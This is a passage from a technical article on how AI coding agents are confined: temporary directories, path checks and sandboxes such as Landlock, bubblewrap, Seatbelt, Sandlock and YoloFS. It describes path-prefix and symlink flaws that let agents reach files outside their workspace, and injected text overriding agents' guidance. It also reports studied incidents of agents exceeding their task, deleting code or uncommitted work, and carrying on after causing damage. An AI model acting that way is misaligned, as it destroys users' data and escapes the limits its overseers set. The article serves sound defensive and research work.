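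When the service stops, systemd deletes its temporary files. Until then they sit in a subdirectory of the host's real /tmp. If something deletes that subdirectory, the service behaves strangely until someone restarts it, according to the post *systemd private temp configuration.. a word of caution*. A clean-up script or an agent freeing disk space could easily delete it if either has root privileges.

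Version 257 of systemd, released on 10 December 2024, added the value "disconnected". According to *Systemd 257 released* (2024), this value gives the service a new in-memory filesystem for both directories, so nothing remains in the host's /tmp for anyone to delete. Services that use it can't join each other's /tmp. Two days after the release, Boccassi (2024), in *units*, switched four of systemd's own services to this value to avoid race conditions.

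According to its manual, systemd automatically sets PrivateTmp to "disconnected" for services that run under a temporary UID it chooses. On Arch Linux, this setting almost immediately broke debuginfod, which supplies debugging data and had been using /var/tmp. In *debuginfod*, van der Waa fixed the service by explicitly setting PrivateTmp to "yes", which restored storage on the host.

### Cleaning up, and being cleaned up

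By default, systemd deletes files left in the real /tmp once nobody has read or changed them for 10 days, and files in /var/tmp after 30 days. Debian adopted these limits only in version 13, and only for new installations. The draft release notes in Debian's *Bug#1070482* (2024) describe an override that will keep the old behaviour on upgraded machines. Debian 13 also moved /tmp into memory by default, so files there disappear when the machine restarts.

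Cleaning by age can delete files still in use. Programs that unpack archives often keep the dates stored inside them, and systemd's *Using /tmp/ and /var/tmp/ Safely* warns that such files become candidates for deletion immediately. An agent that unpacks a five-year-old source package and works on it for an afternoon could lose files this way. The guidance recommends locking the directory with the flock system call, since the cleaner skips locked directories and everything under them. The kernel releases the lock when the program exits, even after a crash, so the cleaner can eventually remove abandoned files. For a single file, O_TMPFILE avoids the problem because the file never has a name for the cleaner to find.

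Under the same guidance, programs should avoid guessable names even where PrivateTmp is on. Some containers (packaged environments that run programs apart from the rest of the host) don't allow mount namespaces. The setting may have no effect there, and a service that relied on it alone would then be using the shared /tmp.

Users also share space, so one program that fills an in-memory /tmp can stop everyone else's programs from writing to it. Since version 258, systemd has limited each user to 80% of such a /tmp by default. The limit applies per user, so if A1 uses up Alice's allowance, A2's writes start to fail.

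| Mechanism | What it separates | How | Who cleans up | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pam_namespace, "user" | Users | Mount namespace, one directory per user | Nobody, unless the administrator arranges it | Users can't meet in /tmp; disks attached later may not appear |
| pam_namespace, "tmpdir" or "tmpfs" | Logins | Mount namespace, new storage per login | The module at logout, or the kernel when the last process exits | One user's logins can't meet in /tmp either |
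| macOS directory in /var/folders | Users | Mode 0700 | Apple's helper, after 3 days without access | Idle files vanish; path comparisons fail |
| XDG_RUNTIME_DIR | Users | Mode 0700 | systemd, at the last logout | Programs fail if the variable is unset; unsuitable for large files |
| PrivateTmp=yes | Services | Mount namespace, storage on the host | systemd, when the service stops | Other programs can't reach the service through /tmp |
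| PrivateTmp=disconnected | Services | Mount namespace, new storage in memory | Contents vanish with the service | Services can't join each other's /tmp |

### Two agents in one login

Suppose Alice logs in once and starts A1 and A2 from the same shell. If the server uses pam_namespace, both agents inherit the namespace from her login and see the same /tmp, whichever method the administrator chose. They also have the same XDG_RUNTIME_DIR and the same XDG_SESSION_ID, because the session ID is assigned per login, not per agent. On a Mac they would share one TMPDIR. PrivateTmp doesn't apply, since a harness that Alice starts from a shell isn't a service.

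These mechanisms do keep Bob and his agents out, which matters on a laboratory server. Moving an agent from /tmp to a per-user directory stops other users from squatting on its file names, planting links, or reading its logs. The move helps much less on a single-user laptop, where there are no other users to keep out and A2 can reach A1's temporary files as easily as before.

Alice could log in separately for each agent on a server that uses the "tmpdir" method. Each agent would then have its own /tmp, so the two would no longer overwrite each other's results.txt. This is weak protection against a hostile A2, because Linux normally lets a process use /proc to see the directory tree of another process with the same UID.

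She could also run each agent as a service under her personal copy of systemd. According to the manual, PrivateTmp works for such services if the kernel lets ordinary users create user namespaces, which give a process its own mapping of UIDs. A1 and A2 would then each start with an empty /tmp, whose contents systemd would delete when the agent stopped. Both could still open everything in her home directory.

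## Limiting a process to listed paths

To keep A1 out of the rest of Alice's files, someone has to list the directories it may use, and a program has to check its file accesses against that list. Putting the list in the model's instructions isn't enough. Pirch and colleagues point out that OpenClaw-style agents keep security guidance in text files that only the model interprets, so text that enters the context later can override that guidance.

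Either the harness or the kernel can check access. The harness compares the path in a tool call with its list before opening the file. The kernel follows the path to a file and checks where that file is, however the path was written.

### Comparing path text

Suppose a harness may open files under /work/app, and it tests each request by asking whether the path begins with the characters "/work/app". All of these requests pass:

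| Path in the request | Begins with /work/app | Leads to a file under /work/app |
|---|---|---|
| /work/app/main.py | Yes | Yes |
| /work/app-secrets/keys.txt | Yes | No |
| /work/app/../other/notes.txt | Yes | No |
| /work/app/docs/notes.txt, where "docs" is a symlink to /home/alice | Yes | No |

The request for /work/app-secrets shows the prefix error. The directory is next to /work/app, but its path starts with the same characters. A developer can fix this by comparing whole path components, so that "app-secrets" doesn't match "app". For the path with "..", the harness also has to resolve the ".." before it compares anything. The symlink is harder to catch because it looks like an ordinary name in the path. The harness has to get the canonical path, which contains no links and no "..", from the operating system and compare that.

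Temporary directories for agents are especially prone to the prefix error because their names are often similar. If a harness numbers them, the error makes a grant for /tmp/agent-1 also match /tmp/agent-10.

According to OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code once checked paths by matching prefixes instead of comparing canonical paths, which made it possible to reach files outside the agent's working directory. An attacker needed a directory whose name had the same prefix as the working directory, or the ability to create one, and a way to put untrusted text into the model's context. The flaw, CVE-2025-54794, has a severity score of 7.7 out of 10. Version 0.2.111 fixed it, and Anthropic had already forced users off all versions before 1.0.24 when the advisory came out in August 2025.

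A month earlier, similar flaws had come to light in the reference filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models. Older versions could allow access to unintended files if the path's prefix matched an allowed directory (GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110*, 2025) or if a symlink inside an allowed directory led to them (GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109*, 2025). Version 2025.7.1 fixed both. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported all three flaws.

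A harness that compares canonical paths correctly still has the check-then-use flaw if it then opens the file by name, because another process can put a symlink into the path between the check and the open.

### Checking and opening in one call

Linux 5.6 added openat2, a system call Sarai had proposed, which lets a program check a path and open the file in a single call. The harness opens /work/app once and keeps the file descriptor. For each request, it passes the kernel that descriptor, a path relative to /work/app and the flag RESOLVE_BENEATH.

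The kernel then walks the path from the open directory and returns an error if any step leads outside it. According to the manual page *openat2(2)*, the flag also rejects absolute paths and symlinks with absolute targets. A ".." is allowed if the path stays beneath the directory. If a race prevents the kernel from confirming this, it returns an error and the harness can retry. The prefix error can't occur because the kernel never compares the text of two paths.

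Some projects rely on absolute symlinks. For these, the RESOLVE_IN_ROOT flag makes the kernel treat the open directory as the root of the filesystem. If that directory is /work/app, a link to /etc/settings leads to /work/app/etc/settings.

The harness specifies reading or writing in each call, so it can keep a separate list of paths for each. It needs no administrator rights. But openat2 limits only the calls that use it. If A1 runs a shell command, the command's programs open files with ordinary calls, which the harness's file tool can't restrict. To restrict those calls, the kernel has to limit the whole process and everything it starts.

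### Mounting only the listed directories

Bubblewrap, a Linux program whose command is `bwrap`, does this with a mount namespace. Section by section, it builds a directory tree that contains only what the harness lists. For A1, the harness might ask it to do the following:

1. Create a mount namespace with an empty root directory, held in memory and invisible from the host.
2. Bind mount /usr and a few other system directories read-only, so that the shell and the compiler work.
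3. Bind mount /home/alice/billing at its usual path, with permission to write.
4. Bind mount a new, empty directory at /tmp.
5. Start the shell.

Alice's login keys don't exist in this tree. If A1 tries to open them, directly or through a symlink, it gets "no such file". Tools that hard-code /tmp still work. When the last process exits, the kernel discards the tree, according to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*. Files that A1 wrote through a bind mount remain on the host, so the harness still has to delete the temporary directory from step 4, unless it mounts an in-memory filesystem at /tmp instead.

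Each directory can be read-only or writable, according to GNU Guix's *bubblewrap*. A mount can't be write-only, so a harness needs another mechanism to let A1 add files to a directory without reading what is already there.

Bubblewrap exists partly because container tools such as Docker are unsuitable for ordinary users. According to SteamOS's *Bubblewrap*, a copy of the project's introduction, anyone with access to these tools can easily get a root shell on the host. Bubblewrap needs no administrator rights where the kernel lets ordinary users create user namespaces. Elsewhere, an administrator has to install it as a setuid program. In both cases, it disables setuid programs inside the sandbox, which are a traditional way to escape such confinement.

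The documentation Debian distributes with bubblewrap describes it as a tool for constructing sandboxes, with no security policy of its own, so the protection depends entirely on the arguments the harness passes. If the harness mounts all of /home/alice as writable, A1 can do nearly as much damage as before.

The Linux kernel documentation objects to this use of namespaces because they weren't designed for access control and lack fine-grained restrictions, and because their complexity can lead to security problems when untrusted processes can manipulate them.

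### Landlock

Landlock is a security module in the Linux kernel that leaves the directory tree alone and takes away rights within it. Any process can use it to restrict itself. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, gives the procedure, which a harness could apply to A1 like this:

1. The harness starts a child process that will become A1's shell.
2. The child creates a ruleset and names the actions it will control, such as reading, writing, creating and deleting files. Landlock denies each of these unless a rule allows it. It leaves most other actions alone.
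3. The child opens each directory on the list and adds a rule that connects the open descriptor to a set of permitted actions. It might allow reading and executing in /usr, and also writing, creating and deleting in /home/alice/billing and in A1's temporary directory.
4. It gives up the ability to gain privileges by running setuid programs. Landlock requires this of ordinary processes, which could otherwise interfere with the behaviour of a privileged program by starting it under restrictions.
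5. It applies the ruleset to itself and starts the shell.

The shell and everything it starts inherit the restriction, and none of them can remove it. They can only add more.

When A1 opens a file, the kernel looks for rules on that file and on every directory above it. At least one rule must grant the access, and the usual permission bits must allow it too. Rules belong to directories, not names, so a grant for /work/app has no effect on /work/app-secrets. The path's text matters only in step 3, when the child opens the directory by name. If A2 has planted a symlink under that name, the rule applies to whatever directory the link leads to.

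Rules in a ruleset only add permissions, so a grant for a large directory can't exclude a smaller one inside it. If Alice lets A1 read her whole home directory, she can't use another rule to hide her login keys. Bubblewrap can hide them by mounting an empty directory over them. Salaün recommends granting access as far down the directory tree as possible, for instance read access to ~/doc and read-write access to ~/tmp, instead of read access to the whole home directory.

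A running shell can't gain access to more paths either. If A1 needs a configuration file from another project, the harness, which is still outside the sandbox, must start the next command with a longer list of allowed paths.

Landlock distinguishes kinds of access more finely than the other mechanisms. It has separate rights for reading a file, listing a directory, writing, creating a file, creating a symlink, deleting, and moving a file between directories. It also blocks any move that would add access rights to the file. Otherwise, A1 could move a file from a directory where it may only delete and create files to one where it may read, and then open it.

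If A1 and A2 are in separate sandboxes, Landlock also stops each from using /proc to look into the other's private /tmp. A process under Landlock may trace or inspect another process in this way only if the target is in the same sandbox or in one nested inside it. A1's restrictions apply only to A1, so an agent without a sandbox can still open A1's files, and Alice protects A1 from A2 by restricting A2.

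### What Landlock has missed

Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13, and its developers have extended it in numbered versions. Several of them closed gaps that mattered for files or for getting around file rules:

| Version | What a program could newly restrict | Situation before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Moving and linking files between directories | Landlock refused all such moves, which broke some programs |
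| 3 | Truncating files | A process could empty a file that it had no right to write |
| 6 | Signals, and sockets that have no file name | A process could signal the user's programs outside its sandbox |
| 9 | Connections to sockets that have a file name | A process could contact services outside its sandbox |
| 12 | Creating or joining namespaces, and using the privileges they confer | Other kernel checks applied, but not Landlock's |

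The gap before version 9 was serious for agents. Many background services accept requests through a socket file, for example in XDG_RUNTIME_DIR. If one of these services starts programs on request, those programs run outside A1's sandbox.

As of the October 2026 manual, Landlock can't yet restrict the system calls that read a file's size and dates or change its mode and owner. A1 may therefore be unable to read one of Alice's private files but still able to change its mode so that Bob can read it, if he has access through the directories above it. Landlock also doesn't affect files that a process opened before it restricted itself, so the harness has to close its own descriptors before it starts A1's shell. A process under filesystem rules can't mount anything, so bubblewrap can't run inside a Landlock sandbox, but a Landlock sandbox can run inside bubblewrap.

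A process doesn't need administrator rights to use Landlock, but the kernel must include it and enable it at boot. If it isn't enabled, an administrator has to change the boot settings and restart the machine.

Programmers disagree about what a program should do on an older kernel. Salaün strongly encourages a best-effort approach, in which the program checks which version of Landlock the kernel has and applies the rules that version supports. On a kernel without Landlock, his sample code prints a message and carries on unrestricted. The best-effort approach is reasonable for a document viewer guarding against its own bugs, since partial protection is better than none. It is riskier for an agent that runs commands under the influence of strangers' web pages, because Alice may leave A2 unattended, believing that a limit is in force.

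### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS has neither mount namespaces nor Landlock. Its equivalent is Seatbelt, a sandbox in the kernel that Apple introduced with Leopard. A harness writes a profile, a short text in a language resembling Lisp, and starts a command under it with the program `sandbox-exec`. A typical profile denies everything by default, then allows reading under some directories and writing under others. Reading and writing are separate operations, each with its own list. The command's child processes inherit the profile and can't leave it, and an ordinary user can apply one without administrator rights.

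The kernel compares the rules in a profile with a file's resolved path, after following any symlinks. A symlink in the project folder therefore doesn't give A1 access to files outside that folder. But a rule that allows /tmp doesn't match the files inside it, because /tmp is a symlink to /private/tmp.

The prefix error can also return if a profile uses regular expressions, because a pattern that means "starts with /work/app" also matches /work/app-secrets. The "subpath" filter avoids this because it covers only a directory and everything beneath it.

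Unlike Landlock, Seatbelt supports exceptions, because a later rule overrides an earlier one. A harness can allow access to a project directory and then forbid writing to one folder inside it. The main worry is Apple's support. Apple marks `sandbox-exec` as deprecated in its manual page and has never published full documentation of the profile language.

### Sandlock

A list of paths has to exist before the command starts, but an agent's needs change as it works. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) give the example of installing a package and then running tests. The install needs network access and permission to write to the package directory, while the tests should have neither. Their program, also called Sandlock, is a Linux sandbox of about 7,000 lines of code that lets a harness tighten the rules while a command runs. It doesn't need administrator rights or namespaces.

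Sandlock has the kernel enforce every rule that can be decided before a command runs. Landlock limits file access to the listed paths, with separate lists for reading and writing. Seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a process's system calls, blocks the ones that no command should make. A separate supervisor process handles rules that depend on what the command does, such as which program it starts or which server it contacts. The kernel pauses the system call while the supervisor allows it, refuses it, or carries it out on the command's behalf.

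Such a supervisor can have the same check-then-use flaw in memory that old programs had in /tmp. A system call contains the memory address where the path or network destination is stored. If the supervisor reads that memory and approves the call, the kernel reads it again, and another thread may have changed it in the meantime. Sandlock avoids the problem for paths by leaving them to Landlock. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. When it has to inspect a new program's arguments, it first freezes every process and thread that could alter them. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call.

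Sandlock can also send a command's writes to a separate directory, so that Alice can review the changes before keeping or discarding them. It can run the stages of a job under different rules and connect them with pipes. In one example, a stage with access to a private directory reads a file and passes the contents to a stage that can't open the directory. An agent's developer could use this to keep the stage that reads web pages away from private files. Wang and Zheng add that the rules don't limit what passes through the pipe, so an injected instruction could still travel from one stage to the next.

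In their threat model, the command may run code or read data under an attacker's influence. They trust the kernel, the supervisor and the harness. They exclude side channels, deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources, and attacks that use kernel flaws, which would defeat every mechanism in this section. For hostile users on one machine, they recommend a small virtual machine instead.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks against this model. Sandlock denied reads and writes outside the granted directories and allowed those inside, blocked a connection to a server that wasn't on the list, and enforced its limits on memory and the number of processes. All ten checks gave the results the rules required, which is evidence that the rules work in simple cases, but none of them tested an attempt to escape the sandbox.

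On a six-core workstation, the researchers also found that running `echo` in Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds, about 5 more than without a sandbox. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. They list bubblewrap at about 30 milliseconds, but they describe experiments only with Docker, so that comparison is weaker. Sandlock's delay would hardly slow an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute.

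Wang and Zheng tested sustained work with Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. It handled about 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the noise. Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. Redis mostly exchanges network messages, so this test doesn't show how much Sandlock would slow a compiler, which opens thousands of files. With ordinary file rules, the kernel does the checking and the slowdown is probably small. If Sandlock is capturing writes in its default way, each file operation goes through the supervisor, and Wang and Zheng don't report how long that takes. They found that sending network messages through the supervisor raised a round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. If opening a file took the same extra 35 microseconds, a build that opened 10,000 files would take about a third of a second longer.

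Sandlock requires version 6 of Landlock, which means Linux 6.12 or later, and won't start on older kernels. In this, Wang and Zheng depart from Salaün's best-effort advice. Sandlock's memory limit counts the address space a program requests and can miss some growth, so they consider the kernel's own resource controls stronger against a hostile program. Sandlock can discard file changes but can't take back anything a command has sent over the network.

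Python, Node, the build tool make and the test runner pytest all ran unmodified, but only after the researchers granted each tool access to its temporary directories, such as /tmp, which a compiler uses for intermediate files. On Alice and Bob's server, granting access to /tmp would let A1 back into the directory where A2 and Bob's agents work, and Landlock can't place a different directory at the same path. Alice's harness could instead create a temporary directory for the session, point TMPDIR at it, grant access to it instead of /tmp, and remove it when the session ends. However, tools that hard-code /tmp would then get "permission denied".

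## The temporary directories coding agents were given, 2025 to 2026

When a harness runs commands without a sandbox, A1 can write wherever Alice can, including all of /tmp. If the harness uses a sandbox, its developers have to decide where commands may write besides the project. Codex's developers allowed writes to all of /tmp, while Claude Code's developers set up a separate temporary directory and pointed TMPDIR at it.

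### Codex

When it starts, Codex recommends a mode called workspace-write for any folder under version control, which covers most software projects. Until August 2025, commands in this mode could write to the directory where the user had started Codex and, on a Mac, to the directory named in TMPDIR. Users who also wanted /tmp had to add it to the configuration file, and the sample file included a line for this.

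OpenAI's *feat* (code change 1919) made /tmp writable by default. OpenAI's *Config* (2025) dates the change to 7 August 2025 and credits it to Michael Bolin. Since then, commands have been able to write to the starting directory, to /tmp if the machine has one, and to the directory named in TMPDIR if the variable is set, on any operating system. Users can add other directories.

Bolin also added two settings that remove these grants, `exclude_slash_tmp` and `exclude_tmpdir_env_var`, both false by default. According to his message, setting `exclude_slash_tmp` to false removes the /tmp grant, but the code removes it only when the setting is true, so anyone who followed the message kept the grant. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes the setting correctly.

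Comments in the code give reasons for including TMPDIR. On a Mac the directory is per-user, so other users shouldn't be able to read what an agent writes there. Linux and Windows may not set the variable, but a user can set it to give the model a temporary directory without writing the path into the configuration. Bolin gave no reason for including /tmp, and the privacy argument doesn't apply, since /tmp is open to every user even on a Mac.

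If Alice creates a directory for A1 and starts Codex with TMPDIR pointing to it, A1 can write both to that directory and to all of /tmp. To limit A1 to its own directory, she also has to set `exclude_slash_tmp` to true.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes default write access as "limited to the active workspace". OpenAI explains elsewhere that the workspace includes temporary directories like /tmp, so the term can mislead readers who take it to mean only the project folder. Users can list the workspace directories with the command `/status`.

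In 2026 OpenAI offered a more detailed alternative, permission profiles, which were still in beta when it published *Permissions*. A profile is a named set of rules that allow reading, allow writing or deny both. The built-in profile `:workspace` allows writes to the project and the system's temporary directories. In a custom profile, `:slash_tmp` stands for /tmp and `:tmpdir` for the directory named in TMPDIR, so a user can grant either alone. A custom profile that doesn't build on `:workspace` includes neither unless the user adds it.

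A more specific rule overrides a broader one, and a denial takes precedence if two rules are for the same path. OpenAI gives the example of a profile that denies access to a user's Documents folder but allows writing to one folder inside it. Alice could similarly deny access to /tmp and allow only /tmp/a1, and A1 would then be unable to read or write anywhere else in /tmp.

She would also have to remove her old settings, because Codex doesn't combine them with profiles. If any configuration file it loads still contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex ignores her default profile and uses the older rules, unless an administrator has required profiles. If `sandbox_mode` is set to workspace-write and nothing is excluded, /tmp becomes writable again.

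### Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, it limits shell commands with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on a Mac. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, these commands can write to the working directory, any directories the user has added and a "per-user temp directory". Claude Code sets TMPDIR to this directory for sandboxed commands so that tools that write temporary files work without extra configuration, but tools that hard-code /tmp need separate permission to write there.

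Anthropic's descriptions of which directories are writable by default changed during 2026. *Sandboxing*, from late May, and *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, from early June, list only the working directory as writable. By 11 June, Anthropic was describing a "session temp directory" that TMPDIR pointed to, and by October it called the same directory "per-user".

With one directory per session, A1 and A2 would each have their own, but with one per user, A2 could overwrite A1's files as easily as in /tmp. The change in wording doesn't prove that the software changed, because the writers may only have been correcting their description. Alice can find out which kind she has by having both sessions print TMPDIR from a sandboxed command, then asking A2 to create a file in A1's directory. Even if A2 can't, it may still be able to read A1's files, since sandboxed commands can read most of the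 disk by default.

Commands that run outside the sandbox use the TMPDIR of Alice's shell. If a sandboxed build leaves a file in its TMPDIR, an unsandboxed Docker command that uses TMPDIR to find the file will look in a different directory. Anthropic recommends passing such files through the working directory. This works, but it leaves scratch files in the project, and Alice has to keep them out of version control.

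Since version 2.1.216, users can turn off the file restrictions and keep the network restrictions. When they do, commands use the shell's TMPDIR again, and Claude Code's instructions to the model recommend creating scratch directories with `mktemp -d`. Bob can't access a directory created this way, but A2 can.

### Four other harnesses

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six harnesses. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking permission.) The paper appeared in April 2026, and the researchers later revised it for SOSP, an operating-systems conference. They recorded whether each harness sandboxes shell commands and what its built-in file tools may do outside the project:

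| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands | Mechanism | Built-in file tools outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off unless the user turns it on | bubblewrap | Prompt the user |
| Codex CLI | On, with fallback | Landlock | Prompt for reads, refuse writes |
| Cursor | On, with fallback | Landlock | Allow |
| Gemini CLI | Off unless the user turns it on | Docker | Refuse |
| VS Code Copilot | Off unless the user turns it on | bubblewrap | Refuse |
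| OpenCode | None | None | Prompt the user |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside. The comparison doesn't cover temporary directories, but it shows that four of the six harnesses don't sandbox shell commands by default. Such a command can use all of /tmp, just as Alice's other commands can. Filters and approval prompts may stop some commands before they start, but they don't limit where a running command writes.

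An agent's shell commands and built-in tools can also have different file access. Gemini CLI's file tools reject paths outside the project, but its shell commands can open them unless the optional sandbox is on. Zed, a code editor with its own agent, has a newer sandbox that gives terminal commands a writable temporary location, which varies by platform.

### What 290 reports show

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and the US vulnerability database. In total, 158 reports described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing damage. The researchers classified 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed its labels.

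Of the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 42% involved damage outside the project, to system files, personal files or secrets. The user permanently lost data in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell how recovery went. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

These numbers don't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counted the sessions that went well, and people rarely report those. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but we can't say which is riskier without knowing how much people use each. The study is much better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often they do.

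The researchers attributed 168 reports partly to the model, 218 to the harness and 105 to the user, with some reports counted more than once. The model went beyond the task in 50 reports. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Among the harness problems, fixed access rules that were too strict or too loose for the task contributed to 130 reports, and failed guardrails contributed to 147. In the most common guardrail failure, found in 77 reports, shell commands bypassed rules that applied only to the built-in tools.

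### The arguments over /tmp

Coding agents need access to /tmp because ordinary development tools expect it. Compilers keep intermediate files there, test suites create throwaway projects, and many scripts contain the path. On 1 August 2025, OpenAI (2025) added an option to turn off Codex's default writable directories. Most of Codex's integration tests worked in TMPDIR, so without the option its developers couldn't check that the sandbox made other folders read-only. Wang and Zheng had to grant temporary directories before common tools would run in Sandlock.

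The other half of the argument is that users turn off a sandbox that gets in the way. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't fit the work, either because it blocked legitimate commands such as test suites and builds, or because it failed to protect files it had left accessible. When a command fails, the harness offers to run it without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, people turn the sandbox off altogether. Anthropic gives a similar reason for having a sandbox, which is that people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they approve.

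If Alice turns her sandbox off, A1 can write to her home directory as well as /tmp, so a looser sandbox that she leaves on may protect her better than a strict one she turns off. This argument is strong, but its strength depends on how many failures a missing /tmp causes, and the study doesn't separate these from failures caused by blocked builds or GPU access.

The argument also justifies less access than Codex grants. A tool with /tmp written into its code needs a writable directory at that path, but it doesn't have to be the one Bob uses. Bubblewrap can give the tool a private directory there. Landlock and Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, can't, so a developer who relies on either must grant the real /tmp or let such tools fail. Zhong and colleagues list Landlock as Codex's mechanism, which may explain its default, though OpenAI's code comments don't mention this.

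The argument against a shared directory is that it exposes A1 to squatting and planted text, and exposes the files of Alice's other sessions to A1. Agents that go beyond their task make broad write access more dangerous, even without an attacker.

One report in the study describes such an accident between sessions, though in a project folder. A user was running several instances of Claude Code when one reset the main working directory to the version on the server, destroying two days of uncommitted work. In another report, a subagent's output file grew to 851 gigabytes and filled the disk. A private directory would not have prevented either accident, because the first involved a shared project and the second a shared disk.

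A private directory at /tmp is a better default than the real /tmp wherever the sandbox can provide one. It is worse only when sessions or users need to exchange files there, and they can instead use a directory that Alice grants for that purpose.

### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues think any fixed list of paths is a poor fit for agents, because nobody can predict which files a task will need. Their alternative, YoloFS, is a filesystem that sits between the agent and the ordinary filesystem. It lets the agent work freely and holds back its changes until the user accepts them. Each of A1's commands runs with YoloFS as its root directory, so every file it opens, including files in /tmp, goes through YoloFS.

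1. When A1 changes one of Alice's files, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store, and A1 edits the copy. If A1 deletes a file, YoloFS only hides it from A1.
2. A table in memory records what each path should show A1: a stored copy, an original file or nothing. To rename a file, YoloFS changes the table without copying the contents.
3. After each command, YoloFS marks the current state as a snapshot and gives A1 a list of the files that changed. If the list looks wrong, A1 can go back to an earlier snapshot.
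4. At the end, Alice reviews all the remaining changes and either commits them to the real filesystem or discards them. A1 can't commit its own changes.

Going back doesn't erase the later snapshots, so A1 can return to them if going back was a mistake. When A1 opens a file for writing, YoloFS makes a new copy if A1 last changed the file before the latest snapshot, which preserves the old version. OverlayFS, the layered filesystem built into Linux, can also hold changes back, but it copies a file's full contents to rename it and needs an extra layer for every snapshot. In the researchers' tests, it failed at about 50 snapshots.

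None of this protects secrets, because once A1 has read a file, that can't be undone. YoloFS therefore also applies a rule to each path. A path without its own rule inherits one from the nearest directory above that has one. The rule can allow access, make the path read-only, deny access, or ask Alice about all access or only about writes. When a command touches a path with an "ask" rule, the kernel pauses it and shows her the path, the operation and the program's name. She can allow or refuse, and save her answer as a rule. If she doesn't reply in time, YoloFS refuses. Unlike Landlock rules, these can be loosened while the agent is running.

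This design would separate temporary files well. If A1 and A2 each ran in their own YoloFS session, both could write to /tmp/results.txt and see only their own version, even with tools that hard-code the path. The researchers note that staging gives agents working at the same time separate views of a shared workspace, but they don't describe any special treatment of temporary files. If A1's scratch files were still there when Alice committed, they would presumably go into the real /tmp with the rest of A1's work, and a second commit could then clash with the first. A1 could also read anything in the real /tmp that the rules allowed, including text Bob had left there.

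### How well YoloFS worked

To test whether agents could notice and undo damage, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does something destructive, such as a code formatter that deletes documentation or a packaging step that deletes the source. Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the command in all but one task, where it examined the program first and asked the user. Copilot also avoided one. Gemini ran the command in nine tasks and couldn't run it in the other two. Codex asked to run the commands outside its sandbox, which the researchers counted as neither success nor failure because the prompt didn't reveal the hidden damage.

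With YoloFS, Claude Code undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks without being prompted to look for it. After the formatter ran, for instance, it found two source files rewritten and two documents deleted, restored the snapshot, and only then read the script. In the other three tasks, it accepted the damage as normal. For example, it considered it safe that an install script had replaced the project's settings with production defaults. The changes were still waiting for the user's approval, but nobody tested whether a person would catch them. According to the study, users often approve things without looking, and a review at the end of a long session could also be long.

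The researchers also kept the projects small, between 10 and 41 lines of code, so that agents could spot unexpected effects. A deleted file is much harder to notice in a build that changes thousands of files.

A second experiment measured how often each harness interrupted its user during 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task | Interruptions per task |
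|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.9 | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions, but Codex interrupted the user as rarely as Claude Code did with YoloFS, and it completed every task. Codex needed more tool calls because it often tried a command in its sandbox, failed and ran it again outside with permission. Gemini failed mostly because its built-in rules refuse paths outside the project. A program answered all the prompts, always choosing "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again". The experiment therefore shows how often a harness asks, but gives little evidence about whether people would give good answers.

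Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. Reading and writing a one-gigabyte file took about as long with YoloFS as with Ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem underneath, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. Another test applied a series of patches to the Linux kernel and rebuilt it after each. YoloFS was about as fast as Ext4 until the end, when committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

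YoloFS is harder to set up than Landlock. It is a kernel filesystem for Linux 6.8 and 7.0, and Alice would need the administrator to install it on the laboratory server, while she can apply Landlock to her own agents wherever the kernel has it enabled.

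## Temporary files that leaked from agents in 2026

The path grants described so far limit the commands an agent runs. The harness also writes its own files, such as logs, transcripts and copies of the model's answers, with its user's full rights. In 2026 Anthropic and the developers of OpenClaw both published advisories about such files. Other users of the host could read some of the files, and planted links could redirect writes meant for others.

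### The /copy command in Claude Code

Claude Code's /copy command copies one of the model's responses. From version 2.1.59 until 2.1.128, it wrote the response to /tmp/claude/response.md, the same path for every user. MITRE's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026), the official record of the flaw, gives the file's mode as 0644 and its directory's as 0755, which let other users on the computer read the file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's advisory of 25 June, which credits a researcher on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws to companies. OSV's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) lists 54 affected releases.

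The first harm was disclosure. If Alice used /copy on the laboratory server, Bob could pass through the directory and read the file at any time until something overwrote or deleted it. If A1 had been investigating why her billing program couldn't connect to its database, A1's answer might well quote the connection settings, including the password.

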